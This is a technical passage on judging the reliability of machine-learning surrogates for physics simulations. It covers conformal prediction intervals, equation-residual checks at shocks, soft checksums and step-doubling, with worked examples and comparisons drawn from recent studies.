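The gains were larger on nine data sets with between 2 and 32,000 inputs, where the training data left out a middle band of output values. With the simpler version of the second score, PAGER missed an average of 6.3% by the same measure, against 12.1% for DEUP. On an airfoil data set with five inputs, PAGER missed 0.75% and DEUP missed 8.81%, but on one artificial function PAGER did slightly worse than DEUP. The simpler version was also faster, taking 1.6 seconds for 1,000 predictions, while DEUP took 18.

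PAGER's risk levels are relative because it sets the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the predictions it receives. Some predictions always get the highest risk rating, even if the surrogate is accurate on all of them, and some get the lowest even if it is wrong on all of them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has begun to use PAGER in multiscale simulations, where the program calls the physics code for any time step that PAGER flags.

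## What can an error bound calibrated on held-out cases guarantee?

Conformal prediction uses a surrogate's errors on held-out cases to put an interval around each new prediction. The intervals contain the true value in at least a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the surrogate is, provided that the new cases arise in the same way as the held-out ones. It therefore lapses when an optimiser uses the surrogate's predictions to choose designs. The share is an average over all cases, so 90% intervals can miss the true value in every case near a regime boundary if those cases make up less than a tenth of the total.

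### From held-out errors to an interval

Split conformal prediction, the version most often applied to surrogates, needs a set of calibration cases, which are simulations that played no part in training. Engineers run the surrogate on each of these $n$ cases and record its error, $|y-\hat y|$. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

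where $\alpha$ is the share of misses they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If that error is $q$, the interval for every new prediction runs from $\hat y - q$ to $\hat y + q$. Some versions sort equation residuals instead of errors, which removes the need for reference solutions.

The guarantee needs one assumption, that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This means that the $n+1$ cases are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$. If no two errors are equal,

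$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\left(|y-\hat y| \le q\right) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the surrogate's accuracy. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a large network that had not been trained on plasma simulations and to a smaller one that they had trained further on them. With a 90% target, the intervals contained 89.95% of the true values for the first network and 89.78% for the second, but they were four times as wide for the first, so coverage has to be read together with width.

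Random draws from a fixed range of inputs are exchangeable, but many sets of simulations are not random draws. For example, four simulations of one race-car wing at different heights have similar errors, so they do not represent four new wings. Reusing calibration cases can also weaken the guarantee. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) calibrated its intervals on cases already used to help choose the final networks, so its guarantee is only approximate. The intervals still covered 91.6% of the test cases against a target of 90%.

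### How much coverage varies with few calibration cases

With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the bound is the 18th smallest error. Another 19 cases would give a different bound, which would cover a different share of new cases. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show that the coverage $C$ follows a beta distribution,

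$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(C) = \frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

For 19 cases, the variance of the coverage is $18 \times 2/(20^2 \times 21) = 0.0043$, a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The average coverage is 90% in every row of the table.

| Calibration cases | Error that sets the bound | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
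|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points | Below 0.1% |

With eight cases or fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only interval that satisfies the guarantee is infinitely wide.

An engineer usually has one calibration set, so an average over many possible sets is of limited use. In an example with 100 calibration cases, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues found that about 46% of sets gave coverage below 90%, and about 10% gave coverage below 86%. They propose a different guarantee, in which the engineer chooses a minimum coverage $C_{\min}$ and a confidence level, and takes the smallest position $m$ in the ranking for which

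$$P(C \ge C_{\min}) \ge \text{confidence}, \qquad C \sim \text{Beta}(m,\,n+1-m).$$

For 100 cases, a minimum of 90% and a confidence of 95%, this gives the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals become about a fifth wider.

The proposal cannot make up for a very small calibration set. With $n$ cases, the most cautious choice of bound is the largest error, and the chance that its coverage falls below $C_{\min}$ is $C_{\min}^{\,n}$. For 19 cases and a minimum of 90%, that chance is $0.9^{19} = 13.5\%$, so no choice of error gives 95% confidence, which would require at least 29 cases. With 19 cases, an engineer can be 95% confident of covering at least 85% of new cases by using the largest error, or at least 77% by using the 18th smallest. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting a lower minimum or a lower confidence when the intervals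 would otherwise be too wide, and they provide software for the calculation.

### Missing every case near a regime boundary

Suppose a surrogate predicts a wing's lift coefficient to within 0.01 in 92% of cases, and the other 8% lie near stall, where it is wrong by 0.2 to 0.4. The 90th-percentile error then comes from an ordinary case and is at most 0.01. Intervals extending that far on either side of each prediction meet the 90% guarantee because they contain the true lift coefficient in 90 of every 100 cases, but they miss it in all eight cases near stall.

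The calibration set could reveal this, since about eight of its largest errors would come from one narrow range of angles, but the method reduces all the errors to a single number. That number can also change abruptly from one calibration set to another. With 99 cases, the bound is the 90th smallest error, which comes from an ordinary case if at most nine of the 99 lie near stall. This happens in about 73% of random calibration sets. In the other 27%, the bound is at least 0.2, and the intervals for the surrogate's accurate predictions are at least 20 times as wide as necessary.

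Engineers would prefer 90% coverage for each kind of case, which statisticians call conditional coverage. According to *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025), no method can meaningfully guarantee this without further assumptions about the data. Methods can still come closer to it.

Engineers can divide the inputs into groups and calibrate each group separately, so that the guarantee holds within each group, including the one near stall. They have to define the groups from the inputs alone, for example with a classifier that estimates where the boundary lies, and they need enough calibration cases in each. A random sample of 99 would include about eight near stall, one too few for a finite 90% interval. Reaching the 29 cases that the small-dataset guarantee requires would take about 360 random simulations. Drawing extra inputs at random from within the stall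 group would take fewer. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues see group-by-group calibration as a main use for their method, because physical models with steep gradients often have very uneven errors.

Another option is to let the width vary from case to case. The score becomes

$$\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is any estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble, and the interval is $\hat y \pm q\,\sigma(x)$. In the lift example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.01 for ordinary cases and 0.2 near stall. The scores are then at most 1 for ordinary cases and between 1 and 2 near stall, so the intervals are narrow for the first group and wide for the second. The overall guarantee holds for any $\sigma$, but a poor one leaves the original problem in place. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, for instance, returns the same variance whether or not the wing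 stalls between two runs.

Gopakumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with forecasts of sunlight reaching the ground. Intervals with one calibrated width for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) were wide even at night, when the true value is close to zero, because the same lead time falls in daylight for forecasts that start at other hours. Intervals scaled by the network's own uncertainty estimate were very narrow at night.

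Varying the width of the error bound from case to case does not always correct its coverage where the surrogate is overconfident. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) tested surrogates in particle physics that were reliable up to a mass of about 400 GeV and overconfident above it. Neither ordinary nor adaptive conformal intervals corrected the overconfidence at high mass. A new method that calibrates locally came close to its 68% coverage target across the mass range, except where the data were too sparse.

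### Whole fields and several outputs

A surrogate that predicts a field makes thousands or millions of predictions at once. Gopakumar and colleagues calibrate each cell separately, using its errors across the calibration simulations. They tested this on problems ranging from 32 output values to a weather forecast with 20.6 million. With a 90% target, average coverage was between 89% and 95%. For a network that predicts waves on a surface, intervals from dropout sampling covered 4.45% of the true values before calibration and 90.3% afterwards.

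These guarantees apply to each cell separately, so they work poorly for a moving shock. Suppose a surrogate always misplaces the step by 5 cells in the earlier 1,000-cell field, and the true step is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of 500 cells. Each cell is then wrong in at most about 1% of simulations, so with a large calibration set its 90% interval has zero width. The table compares this per-cell guarantee with two other kinds.

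| Calibration | What the 90% guarantee covers | Bound in this example | Does it include the error at the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell by cell | Each cell, in 90% of simulations | 0 | Never |
| Share of the field | At least 90% of the cells, in 90% of simulations | 0 | Never |
| Whole field at once | Every cell, in 90% of simulations | 1, the full height of the step | Always |

Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, developed a method of the second kind. They train one network to predict the field and another to predict the size of its error in each cell. For each calibration simulation, they divide the true error in each cell by the predicted error and record the ratio that 90% of the cells stay below. They then rank these ratios in the usual way to choose one factor for scaling the predicted errors. In a test on flow through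 porous material with 500 calibration simulations, the method's coverage followed the beta distribution closely. An earlier method with the same target covered about 98% of the cases because its bands were up to 2.4 times as wide.

The guarantee holds only for the grid used in calibration. When Stent and Boullé ran the same networks directly on a finer grid, coverage fell to zero at every calibration resolution they tried. When they instead interpolated the coarse predictions onto the finer grid, coverage was almost zero for coarse grids of up to 42 cells a side but reached the target at 84.

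For a bound on the whole field at once, the score is the largest scaled error in each simulation. *When Does Cheap Physics Help?* (2026) uses

$$S = \max_x \frac{|y(x)-m(x)|}{s(x)+s_0},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and spread of an ensemble and $s_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling matters here because a fixed bound would be as large everywhere as at the shock. In the step example, if $s+s_0$ is 0.5 in the cells around the step and 0.01 elsewhere, the largest score is 2. The band is then ±1 around the step and only ±0.02 in the rest of the field. If all the members agree on the same wrong position, the spread at the misplaced cells stays at 0.01, the score rises to 100, and the band becomes ±1 even where the prediction is exact.

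Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025) bound the whole field in another way in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*. They compress each field of errors into a few numbers, calibrate a region for those numbers and convert that region back into a set of possible fields, allowing for what the compression leaves out.

The same problem arises with several separate outputs. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) predicted 14 aerodynamic quantities and calibrated 95% intervals on 15,000 cases. When they calibrated each output separately, all 14 intervals contained the true values together in only 58% of test cases. Independent errors would have given $0.95^{14} \approx 49\%$. Calibrating on the largest scaled error among the 14 raised the share from 58% to 94.7% and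 doubled the average interval width.

### New cases that differ from the calibration cases

Lipaei and colleagues also tested 12,000 cases from the extremes of their data, such as very slender wings, where the joint intervals contained all 14 values only 74% of the time. They then divided the calibration cases into four groups by distance from the training data and calibrated each group separately. Relative to the ensemble's spread, the intervals for the most distant group had to be about twice as wide as those for the nearest. Coverage rose to 91%, but the intervals became 55% wider on average. The group-by-group guarantee does not strictly apply here either, because the extreme cases differ from the calibration cases even within each group.

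A more general correction gives each calibration case a weight. If engineers know how likely the new cases are to have each input, compared with the calibration cases, the weight is

$$w(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}.$$

The new case receives a weight in the same way, and the weights sum to 1. The bound is the smallest error for which the calibration cases with errors up to that size have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. This weighting restores the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed. If the new case's weight exceeds $\alpha$, the bound is infinite. With 99 calibration cases whose ratio is 1 and a 90% target, this happens for any new case with a ratio above 11. The correction cannot help for inputs that could never have appeared in the calibration set.

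Engineers who do not know the two probabilities can use a weaker result, which lowers the guaranteed coverage by up to the total variation distance between the two situations. That distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, calculated it for a field of $p$ independent values that all drift by $\delta$ standard deviations between calibration and use:

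$$d = 2\,\Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{p/2}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. For a drift of only 0.1, a single value has $d = 0.06$ and keeps a guarantee of about 84%. With 100 values the guarantee falls to about 38%, and with 1,000 it disappears. Neighbouring cells in a real field are usually correlated, so the loss is often slower. Stiller and colleagues recommend calibrating only the part of the field that matters for the decision.

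They also derived exact weights for linear equations whose starting states follow a bell curve. In their tests, this was the only method that consistently reached the 90% target as the solutions changed over time, although it returned infinite intervals for some cases. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear equations, including those that produce shocks. Gopakumar and colleagues saw a similar loss of coverage in measurements from a fusion experiment when they applied intervals calibrated on one plasma discharge to a different kind of discharge.

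### Designs that an optimiser chooses

Optimisers tend to leave the region covered by the training data, but even when they stay inside it, choosing designs by their predictions breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, 32 candidates have the same true drag. If they are random draws just like the calibration cases, and errors are equally likely in both directions, each 90% interval has a 5% chance of lying entirely below the true drag. The candidate with the lowest predicted drag has the most favourable error, so its interval contains the true drag only if none of the 32 intervals is too low. With a large calibration set, the probability that none is too low is $0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$.

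If the number of candidates is fixed in advance, a higher coverage target can solve this part of the problem. If the intervals for the 32 candidates each have about 99.7% coverage, the chance that any of them misses is at most 10%, so the same limit applies to whichever candidate the engineer picks. This takes at least 319 calibration cases, and the candidates must still be exchangeable with them.

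An optimiser that proposes new designs after each round creates a harder problem, because its proposals depend on the surrogate, which depends on the earlier data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift and extends conformal prediction to handle it for any regression model. The weight for each known case reflects how likely the search would have been to propose it if the surrogate had been trained on the other cases. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) estimates these weights from samples, and in its tests the estimates gave nearly the same coverage as exact weights. It also notes that the shift grows as the search becomes more intense. The weights require a search that draws its proposals from a probability distribution, so they do not directly apply to one that always returns a single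 best design.

Lipaei and colleagues made no such correction, and they state that their guarantee does not cover designs chosen by a search. They screened 16,384 glider wings, rejected any too far from the training data, and used the pessimistic end of each interval to judge drag and loads. They then settled on 20 wings before simulating each at three speeds. The joint 95% intervals contained all 14 true values in 58 of the 60 simulations.

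Judging the wings by the pessimistic end of their intervals probably helped, because a wing could not be selected just for having a wide interval that included low drag. Many of the 20 wings were also chosen to differ from one another, so they were less likely to share the most favourable errors than the 20 wings with the best predictions. The solver assumes that the air stays attached to the wing, so none of the designs could stall in the simulation.

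## Can a prediction be checked without running the simulation?

Engineers can check a prediction without a new simulation by inserting the predicted field into the governing equations and measuring the mismatch, or by comparing several of the surrogate's outputs that ought to agree. Both methods pick out many bad predictions. In a 2026 study of low-speed airfoils, the equation mismatch identified the worst tenth of the predictions with an AUROC of about 0.9. But neither method measures the error itself. A prediction with a shock in the wrong place can satisfy the equations exactly, and the usual formula for the mismatch gives a large value at a shock even when the prediction is right.

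### Putting the field into the equations

For steady, low-speed flow in two dimensions, the residuals for mass and for momentum in the direction of flight are

$$r_c = \partial_x u + \partial_y v, \qquad r_x = \partial_x p + u\,\partial_x u + v\,\partial_y u - \nu_{\text{eff}}\left(\partial_x^2 u + \partial_y^2 u\right),$$

where $\partial_x$ and $\partial_y$ are rates of change in the two directions, $u$ and $v$ are the two components of velocity, $p$ is the pressure divided by the density, and $\nu_{\text{eff}}$ is the viscosity including the effect of turbulence. Both are zero everywhere for an exact solution. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, compute them from the differences between neighbouring cells of the predicted field, so the calculation needs no reference solution.

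A prediction can have a small residual and still have a large error. A field with the same velocity and pressure everywhere has zero residual, because every derivative in the equations is zero, yet it describes air flowing straight through the wing. Jabbary and Ghanavati therefore add a penalty for air that moves at the wing's surface, and another for departures from the oncoming flow at the outer edge of the grid.

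Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, use a formula that turns residuals into a limit on the error:

$$\text{error} \le C_r\,\varepsilon_r + C_b\,\delta_b + C_0\,\delta_0.$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the size of the residual inside the domain, $\delta_b$ is the mismatch at the boundary and $\delta_0$ is the mismatch in the initial state. The three constants depend on the equation. For a stretched string of length $L$ under a load, $C_r = L^2/8$ and $C_b = 1$. The error has the shape of a string loaded by the residual, and a uniform load of $\varepsilon_r$ bends a string by $\varepsilon_r L^2/8$ at its middle.

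Other equations have much larger constants. In the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations, a wave-shaped error with frequency $\omega$ leaves a residual $|\omega^2-\kappa^2|$ times as large, where $\kappa$ is set by the frequency of the vibration. If $\omega^2 = 100$ and $\kappa^2 = 99.8$, a residual of 0.01 can come from an error of 0.05. For the string, where $\kappa = 0$, the same residual at the same $\omega$ means an error of only 0.0001. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) points out that, without a stability inequality of this kind, a small residual does not imply a small error.

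Engineers can also estimate the error directly. If $R(\hat u)$ is the residual of the prediction $\hat u$ and $R'(\hat u)$ describes how the residual responds to small changes in the field, the estimated error $e$ solves

$$R'(\hat u)\,e = -R(\hat u).$$

One linear solve can estimate a prediction's error without a full simulation. According to *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026), the estimate is accurate when the prediction is already close to the solution. A prediction that misplaces a shock is not close in this sense, because its error between the predicted and true shock positions is the full height of the jump.

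### The residual of a correct shock

The Burgers equation without viscosity shows what happens at a shock:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{u^2}{2}\right) = 0.$$

Suppose that $u$ is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, with a stationary shock in between. On a line of 101 cells, each 0.01 wide, the correct discrete answer has 50 cells at 1, one at 0 and 50 at −1. One way to compute the residual is to multiply $u$ in each cell by the slope between its two neighbours. Another is to repeat the solver's own calculation, which adds up what flows through the faces of each cell:

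$$r_i = \frac{F_{i+1/2}-F_{i-1/2}}{\Delta x}, \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\left(u_{\text{left}}^2,\,u_{\text{right}}^2\right).$$

This is Godunov's scheme, a standard method for shocks. The formula for $F$ applies wherever the left value is at least as large as the right one. The table gives the largest residual from each method and the total of $u$ over the line. That total should be 0 because the initial total was 0 and equal amounts flow in and out at the ends.

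| Prediction | Residual from slopes | Solver's own residual | Total of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shock, cells 0.01 wide | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct shock, cells 0.005 wide | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Shock 5 cells out of place | 50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average of two shocks, 10 cells to either side | 25 | 37.5 | 0 |

The residual computed from slopes doubles when the cells halve, although the answer is correct on both grids. It is also lower for the blurred average than for the correct shock. According to *wPINNs* (2022), this happens because the residual of a smooth approximation to a shock grows without limit as the shock becomes thinner. *Coupled Integral PINN for Discontinuity* (2024) explains that once a shock has formed, the equation no longer has a solution in terms of derivatives. The change inside a region still equals the inflow minus the outflow, and the solver's own residual is this balance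 computed for each cell.

The solver's residual detects the blurred average, because the flows on either side of each half-height step do not balance. It does not detect the misplaced shock, because the flows balance wherever the shock is. Checking the conserved total detects the misplaced shock but not the blurred average. In this example, the equation does not determine the position of the steady shock. On a real wing, the surrounding flow does, so moving the shock would usually leave some residual.

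A prediction can balance the flows and still be wrong. For example, a jump from −1 up to 1 balances them, but a real wave would spread out into a ramp. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (2026) notes that a further requirement, called the entropy condition, is needed to rule out such solutions.

Engineers who cannot use the solver's own formulas can measure the residual of some reference solutions with their substitute and treat that as the baseline. *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026) does this for water waves and finds a relative residual between 0.000009 and 0.000017 for every reference solution. If the baseline $\eta_h$ is comparable with the prediction's residual $\eta$, the useful quantity is the excess

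$$\sqrt{\eta^2-\eta_h^2},$$

as in *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026). A residual of 0.05 with a baseline of 0.04 gives an excess of 0.03.

The choice of numerical scheme can matter even without shocks. *Label-Free Finite-Volume-Residual Training of Attention Graph Neural Networks for Coupled Thermo-Fluid Fields* (2026) trains networks to minimise a residual instead of matching simulations. In its steady tests, the remaining differences from the reference solver seem to come mainly from the residual and the solver using different schemes.

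### Averages that satisfy the equations

In a linear equation, the average of two solutions is also a solution. Suppose a step moves along a line at a constant speed $c$, so that

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + c\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0.$$

When a surrogate blends two training cases, as in the earlier example of steps at 0.4 and 0.6, its prediction has two half-height steps that both move at the right speed. The residual is zero everywhere because each of the two training solutions has zero residual. Only a comparison with the initial state reveals the error. If the surrogate receives the initial state and returns only later ones, the mismatch appears in the first time step, from the initial state to the first predicted state, so the residual has to include that time step.

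Boundary values must also be checked. For example, a metal rod might have its right end held at 0° and its left end at a temperature that varies from case to case. Its steady temperature is a straight line, and the governing equation requires only that the line has no curvature. A surrogate that averages training cases with left ends at 10° and 30° predicts a line that starts at 20°. If the left end in a new case is at 25°, the residual inside the rod is zero, but the prediction is off by 5° at that end. The formula for the string also applies to the rod, and its limit on the error is exactly this 5° boundary mismatch.

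*Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier* (Chin, 2026) shows that a Fourier neural operator without position inputs cannot learn a boundary value that varies from place to place, because shifting its input only shifts its output. On flow through porous material, the operator's relative error was 63%, and adding the coordinates as inputs reduced it to 1%.

When the density is constant, conservation of mass is a linear equation, so the average of two flows that conserve mass also conserves it exactly. So does a correct flow with every velocity raised by 10%. Checking the momentum equation usually reveals both errors, because that equation multiplies velocities together. A mass check is still useful for detecting drift over many time steps. In *XRePIT* (2025), a program computes the mass residual after each predicted step, compares it with the residual of an earlier solver step and returns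 to the solver when the ratio becomes too large.

### How well residuals rank real predictions

Jabbary and Ghanavati tested the residual on AirfRANS, a public set of low-speed airfoil simulations, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. They ranked the 200 test cases by the residual averaged over each predicted field and compared this with the ranking by true error. The rank correlation was 0.40 for a Fourier-type network on a regular grid, 0.61 for Transolver and 0.85 for MeshGraphNet. MeshGraphNet's correlation is high partly because its errors vary widely, which makes them easier to rank. The AUROC for identifying the worst tenth of the cases was between 0.87 and 0.91.

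Within a single field, the residual was much worse at locating the errors. Its rank correlation with the error was about 0.2 cell by cell and 0.32 after averaging over patches of 16 by 16 cells. The residual is high in a ring around the wing's surface even when the prediction is good, so a high residual there does not mean that the prediction failed.

When Jabbary and Ghanavati applied the airfoil-trained Transolver to a cylinder, the average ring looked much the same as for airfoils, but the residual was higher overall. Far from the surface, it was about seven times as high as for well-predicted airfoils, after adjusting for flow speed.

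A low residual may be a weaker sign of accuracy if the surrogate was trained to reduce it. The grid network with a correlation of 0.40 had a residual term in its training loss. Without that term, the correlation was 0.61 and the velocity and pressure errors away from the surface were smaller, but the pressure error on the surface doubled.

Lowering the residual afterwards does not reliably correct a prediction either. In one test, three rounds of correction by a second network cut the squared error in the main velocity component from 3.92 to 2.29, but the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. Jabbary and Ghanavati attribute this to the baseline, since their formulas leave out one turbulence term and do not give zero for the reference solution. All of these tests use low-speed flow, so they contain no shocks. The correlation also fell to 0.31 for the grid network at angles of attack outside its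 training range, but stayed at 0.75 for a version with a correction network.

### Calibrated residual bounds

Engineers still need a threshold for the residual. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, set one with conformal prediction, using residuals in place of errors. They run the surrogate on $n$ new inputs and compute the residual $D(\hat f(X_i))$ of each prediction. If $q$ is the calibrated limit on the size of these residuals and the next input comes from the same distribution, then

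$$P\left(|D(\hat f(X_{n+1}))| \le q\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The calculation doesn't need the true solution, because its residual is already known to be zero, so calibration is much faster. For a surrogate of two-dimensional fluid flow, calibration and testing took 134 seconds, compared with 20,026 seconds for ordinary conformal prediction, which needed new simulations. For plasma in a magnetic field, the times were 482 and 40,042 seconds. Engineers can also recalibrate for a new range of inputs with little computation.

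The guarantee covers the residual, not the error. On the wave equation, 95% bounds contained 95.5% of the residuals for familiar inputs and 95.4% for unfamiliar ones, although the surrogate's mean squared error was about 140 times as large on the unfamiliar inputs. The calibration adjusts the bounds to whatever residuals the surrogate produces. Gopakumar and colleagues also compare their coverage with that of ensembles and dropout, which was as low as 31% and 44%, respectively, on unfamiliar fluid flows. But the bounds from those methods are meant to cover the true field, which is harder than covering a residual.

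A bound set to cover 90% of cases rejects about 10% of predictions, whether the surrogate is good or bad. The surrogate's quality is reflected in the width of the bound, which Gopakumar and colleagues suggest judging against the residual of one real simulation, computed with the same formulas. They offer bounds for each cell and bounds for the whole field at once. The whole-field bounds suit decisions about whether to accept a complete prediction, but on the Burgers equation they were 50 times as wide as the cell bounds. The formulas also require a regular grid, and the meshes around aircraft are irregular.

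Chin uses the residual to adjust an interval around the predicted value instead. The interval for a prediction $\hat f(x)$ with residual $R(x)$ is

$$\hat f(x) \pm q\left(1+\lambda|R(x)|\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the residual widens it and $q$ comes from the errors on 200 held-out simulations. The intervals contained between 89% and 91% of the true values in six tests with a 90% target. This brings back the need for reference solutions but gives a bound in units of temperature or velocity. The widening only helps if high residuals tend to accompany large errors. At a correctly predicted shock, a residual computed from slopes would widen the interval for no reason.

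### Soft checksums

Other checks do not use the physical equations at all. A checksum is a number that a sender adds to a message, such as the sum of its digits, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and detect a transmission error. Lauer, Blake and Freund (2024), in *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions*, add such a number to a surrogate's output. Their network predicts how strongly hot gas absorbs radiation at 85 frequencies, a calculation that takes up much of the time in fusion simulations. A further output learns to predict a function of the 85 values, either their sum or

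$$C(y) = \sin\left(w\left|\sum_i y_i\right|\right),$$

with a small constant $w$. To check a new case, they compute the function from the 85 predictions and compare it with the extra output. They flag a case if the mismatch is larger than in 99% of the validation cases.

The test used a region of densities and temperatures that was withheld from training. The table gives the share of cases in that region that the check failed to flag, for each of four versions of the training loss.

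| Training loss | Sum | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the predictions and in the extra output | 8.93% | 3.84% |
| The same, with a penalty for mismatches on training cases | 11.08% | 6.31% |
| The same, with a reward for mismatches on random inputs outside the training range | 4.76% | 1.64% |
| With both the penalty and the reward | 13.64% | 7.30% |

The sine probably works better than the sum because a network can match the sum even when its predictions are wrong. The last layer of a regression network is usually linear, so each prediction is a weighted combination $w_i \cdot h$ of the same internal values $h$. If the weights of the extra output equal the sum of the other weights, the extra output equals the sum of the predictions for every input. Least-squares training pushes the weights towards this solution.

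A sum also fails to detect blending at a regime boundary. In the earlier stall example, a surrogate that blends the lift coefficients before and after the stall, 1.2 and 0.8, returns 1.0. An extra output that learned a linear function of the coefficient would return the average of the function's two values, which equals the function applied to 1.0. An extra output that learned the square would return the average of 1.44 and 0.64, which is 1.04, while the square of the prediction is 1.00. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two possible outcomes. Lauer and colleagues did not test such a case.

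The settings were also tuned on the test region, so the miss rates are probably too low, and the method was not compared with ensembles or other checks. The random inputs in the third version of the loss lie outside the range of the training data, so they do not train the network to flag gaps inside that range. Some surrogates can be checked against a physical law without any extra output. In a chemistry surrogate, for example, total mass must stay constant, so a change in the predicted total reveals an error.

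### One long step against two short ones

Surrogates that predict how a system changes over time allow another comparison. A surrogate that can predict any time ahead can reach time $T$ in one step, or in two steps of $T/2$, and the two answers should agree. In May 2026, Lakshmanan and Chopra turned this into a check called step-doubling. If $f(s,T)$ is the prediction from state $s$ over time $T$, the error map is

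$$\hat e(s,T) = \left\lVert f(s,T) - f\left(f(s,T/2),\,T/2\right)\right\rVert.$$

For a field, the check computes a value in each cell and averages these values to score the whole case. It takes two extra runs of one network. The network must be trained to predict many different times ahead, in this case 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 solver frames. If it were trained only on 64 frames, it would not have learned to predict 32 frames ahead.

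The check rests on a property of the true system. If $\Phi_T$ is the true evolution over time $T$, then $\Phi_T(s) = \Phi_{T/2}(\Phi_{T/2}(s))$. Suppose the surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for both $T$ and $T/2$, and the true system magnifies a small difference between two states by at most a factor $L$ over $T/2$. The disagreement then has three possible sources:

- The single long step is at most $\varepsilon$ from the true final state.
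- The first short step is at most $\varepsilon$ from the true halfway state, and the true evolution magnifies this to at most $L\varepsilon$.
- The second short step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

Adding these gives

$$\hat e(s,T) \le \varepsilon\,(2+L).$$

If the surrogate's error is at most 1% and $L = 1.5$, the two answers differ by at most 3.5%. A larger difference shows that the error exceeds 1% in at least one prediction.

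The bound is useless at a shock because $L$ has no useful limit there. Two states that differ by 0.001 may develop shocks one cell apart, so they differ in that cell by the full height of the jump. If the height is 1, $L$ is at least 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 10, which is ten times the height of the jump and larger than any disagreement that could occur. For a ball that just hits or just misses an obstacle, $L$ is infinite. The evidence that the map is large near shocks in practice therefore comes from experiments, not from the bound.

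The bound can also miss errors. Accurate predictions must agree, but inaccurate ones can agree too. If a surrogate moves a shock at speed 1.1 instead of 1.0, the one-step and two-step predictions both put it at a distance of $1.1T$. The disagreement is zero, but the shock is misplaced by $0.1T$.

In an extreme case, Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to make the two answers agree, without any simulation results to match. Over 20 passes through the data, the disagreement fell by a factor of about a million, but the accuracy stayed as poor as at the start. The networks had learned to return their input unchanged, which makes both answers identical.

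Step-doubling does not work for a surrogate that predicts a wing's steady flow from its speed and angle, because there is no time step to divide. It therefore does not help with the missed shock in the ONERA challenge or with a steady prediction of stall.

### Step-doubling against other checks

Lakshmanan and Chopra compared step-doubling with five other scores on waves in a chemical reaction, a gas with shocks and a ball bouncing in a box. They tested how well each score identified the quarter of the test cases with the largest errors, using 80 to 100 cases at a time. The table shows the AUROC for each score, averaged over predictions 16, 32 and 64 frames ahead.

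| Check | Chemical waves | Gas with shocks | Bouncing ball | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread under small random changes to the input | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Steepness of the predicted field | 0.45 | 0.91 | Not applicable | 0.68 |
| Locally adaptive conformal score | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Learned error predictor | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
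| Step-doubling | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Step-doubling has the highest mean, 0.82 against 0.77 for the ensemble, and uses one network instead of three. The learned error predictor's mean is slightly higher than the ensemble's. Step-doubling's lead comes almost entirely from the gas with shocks.

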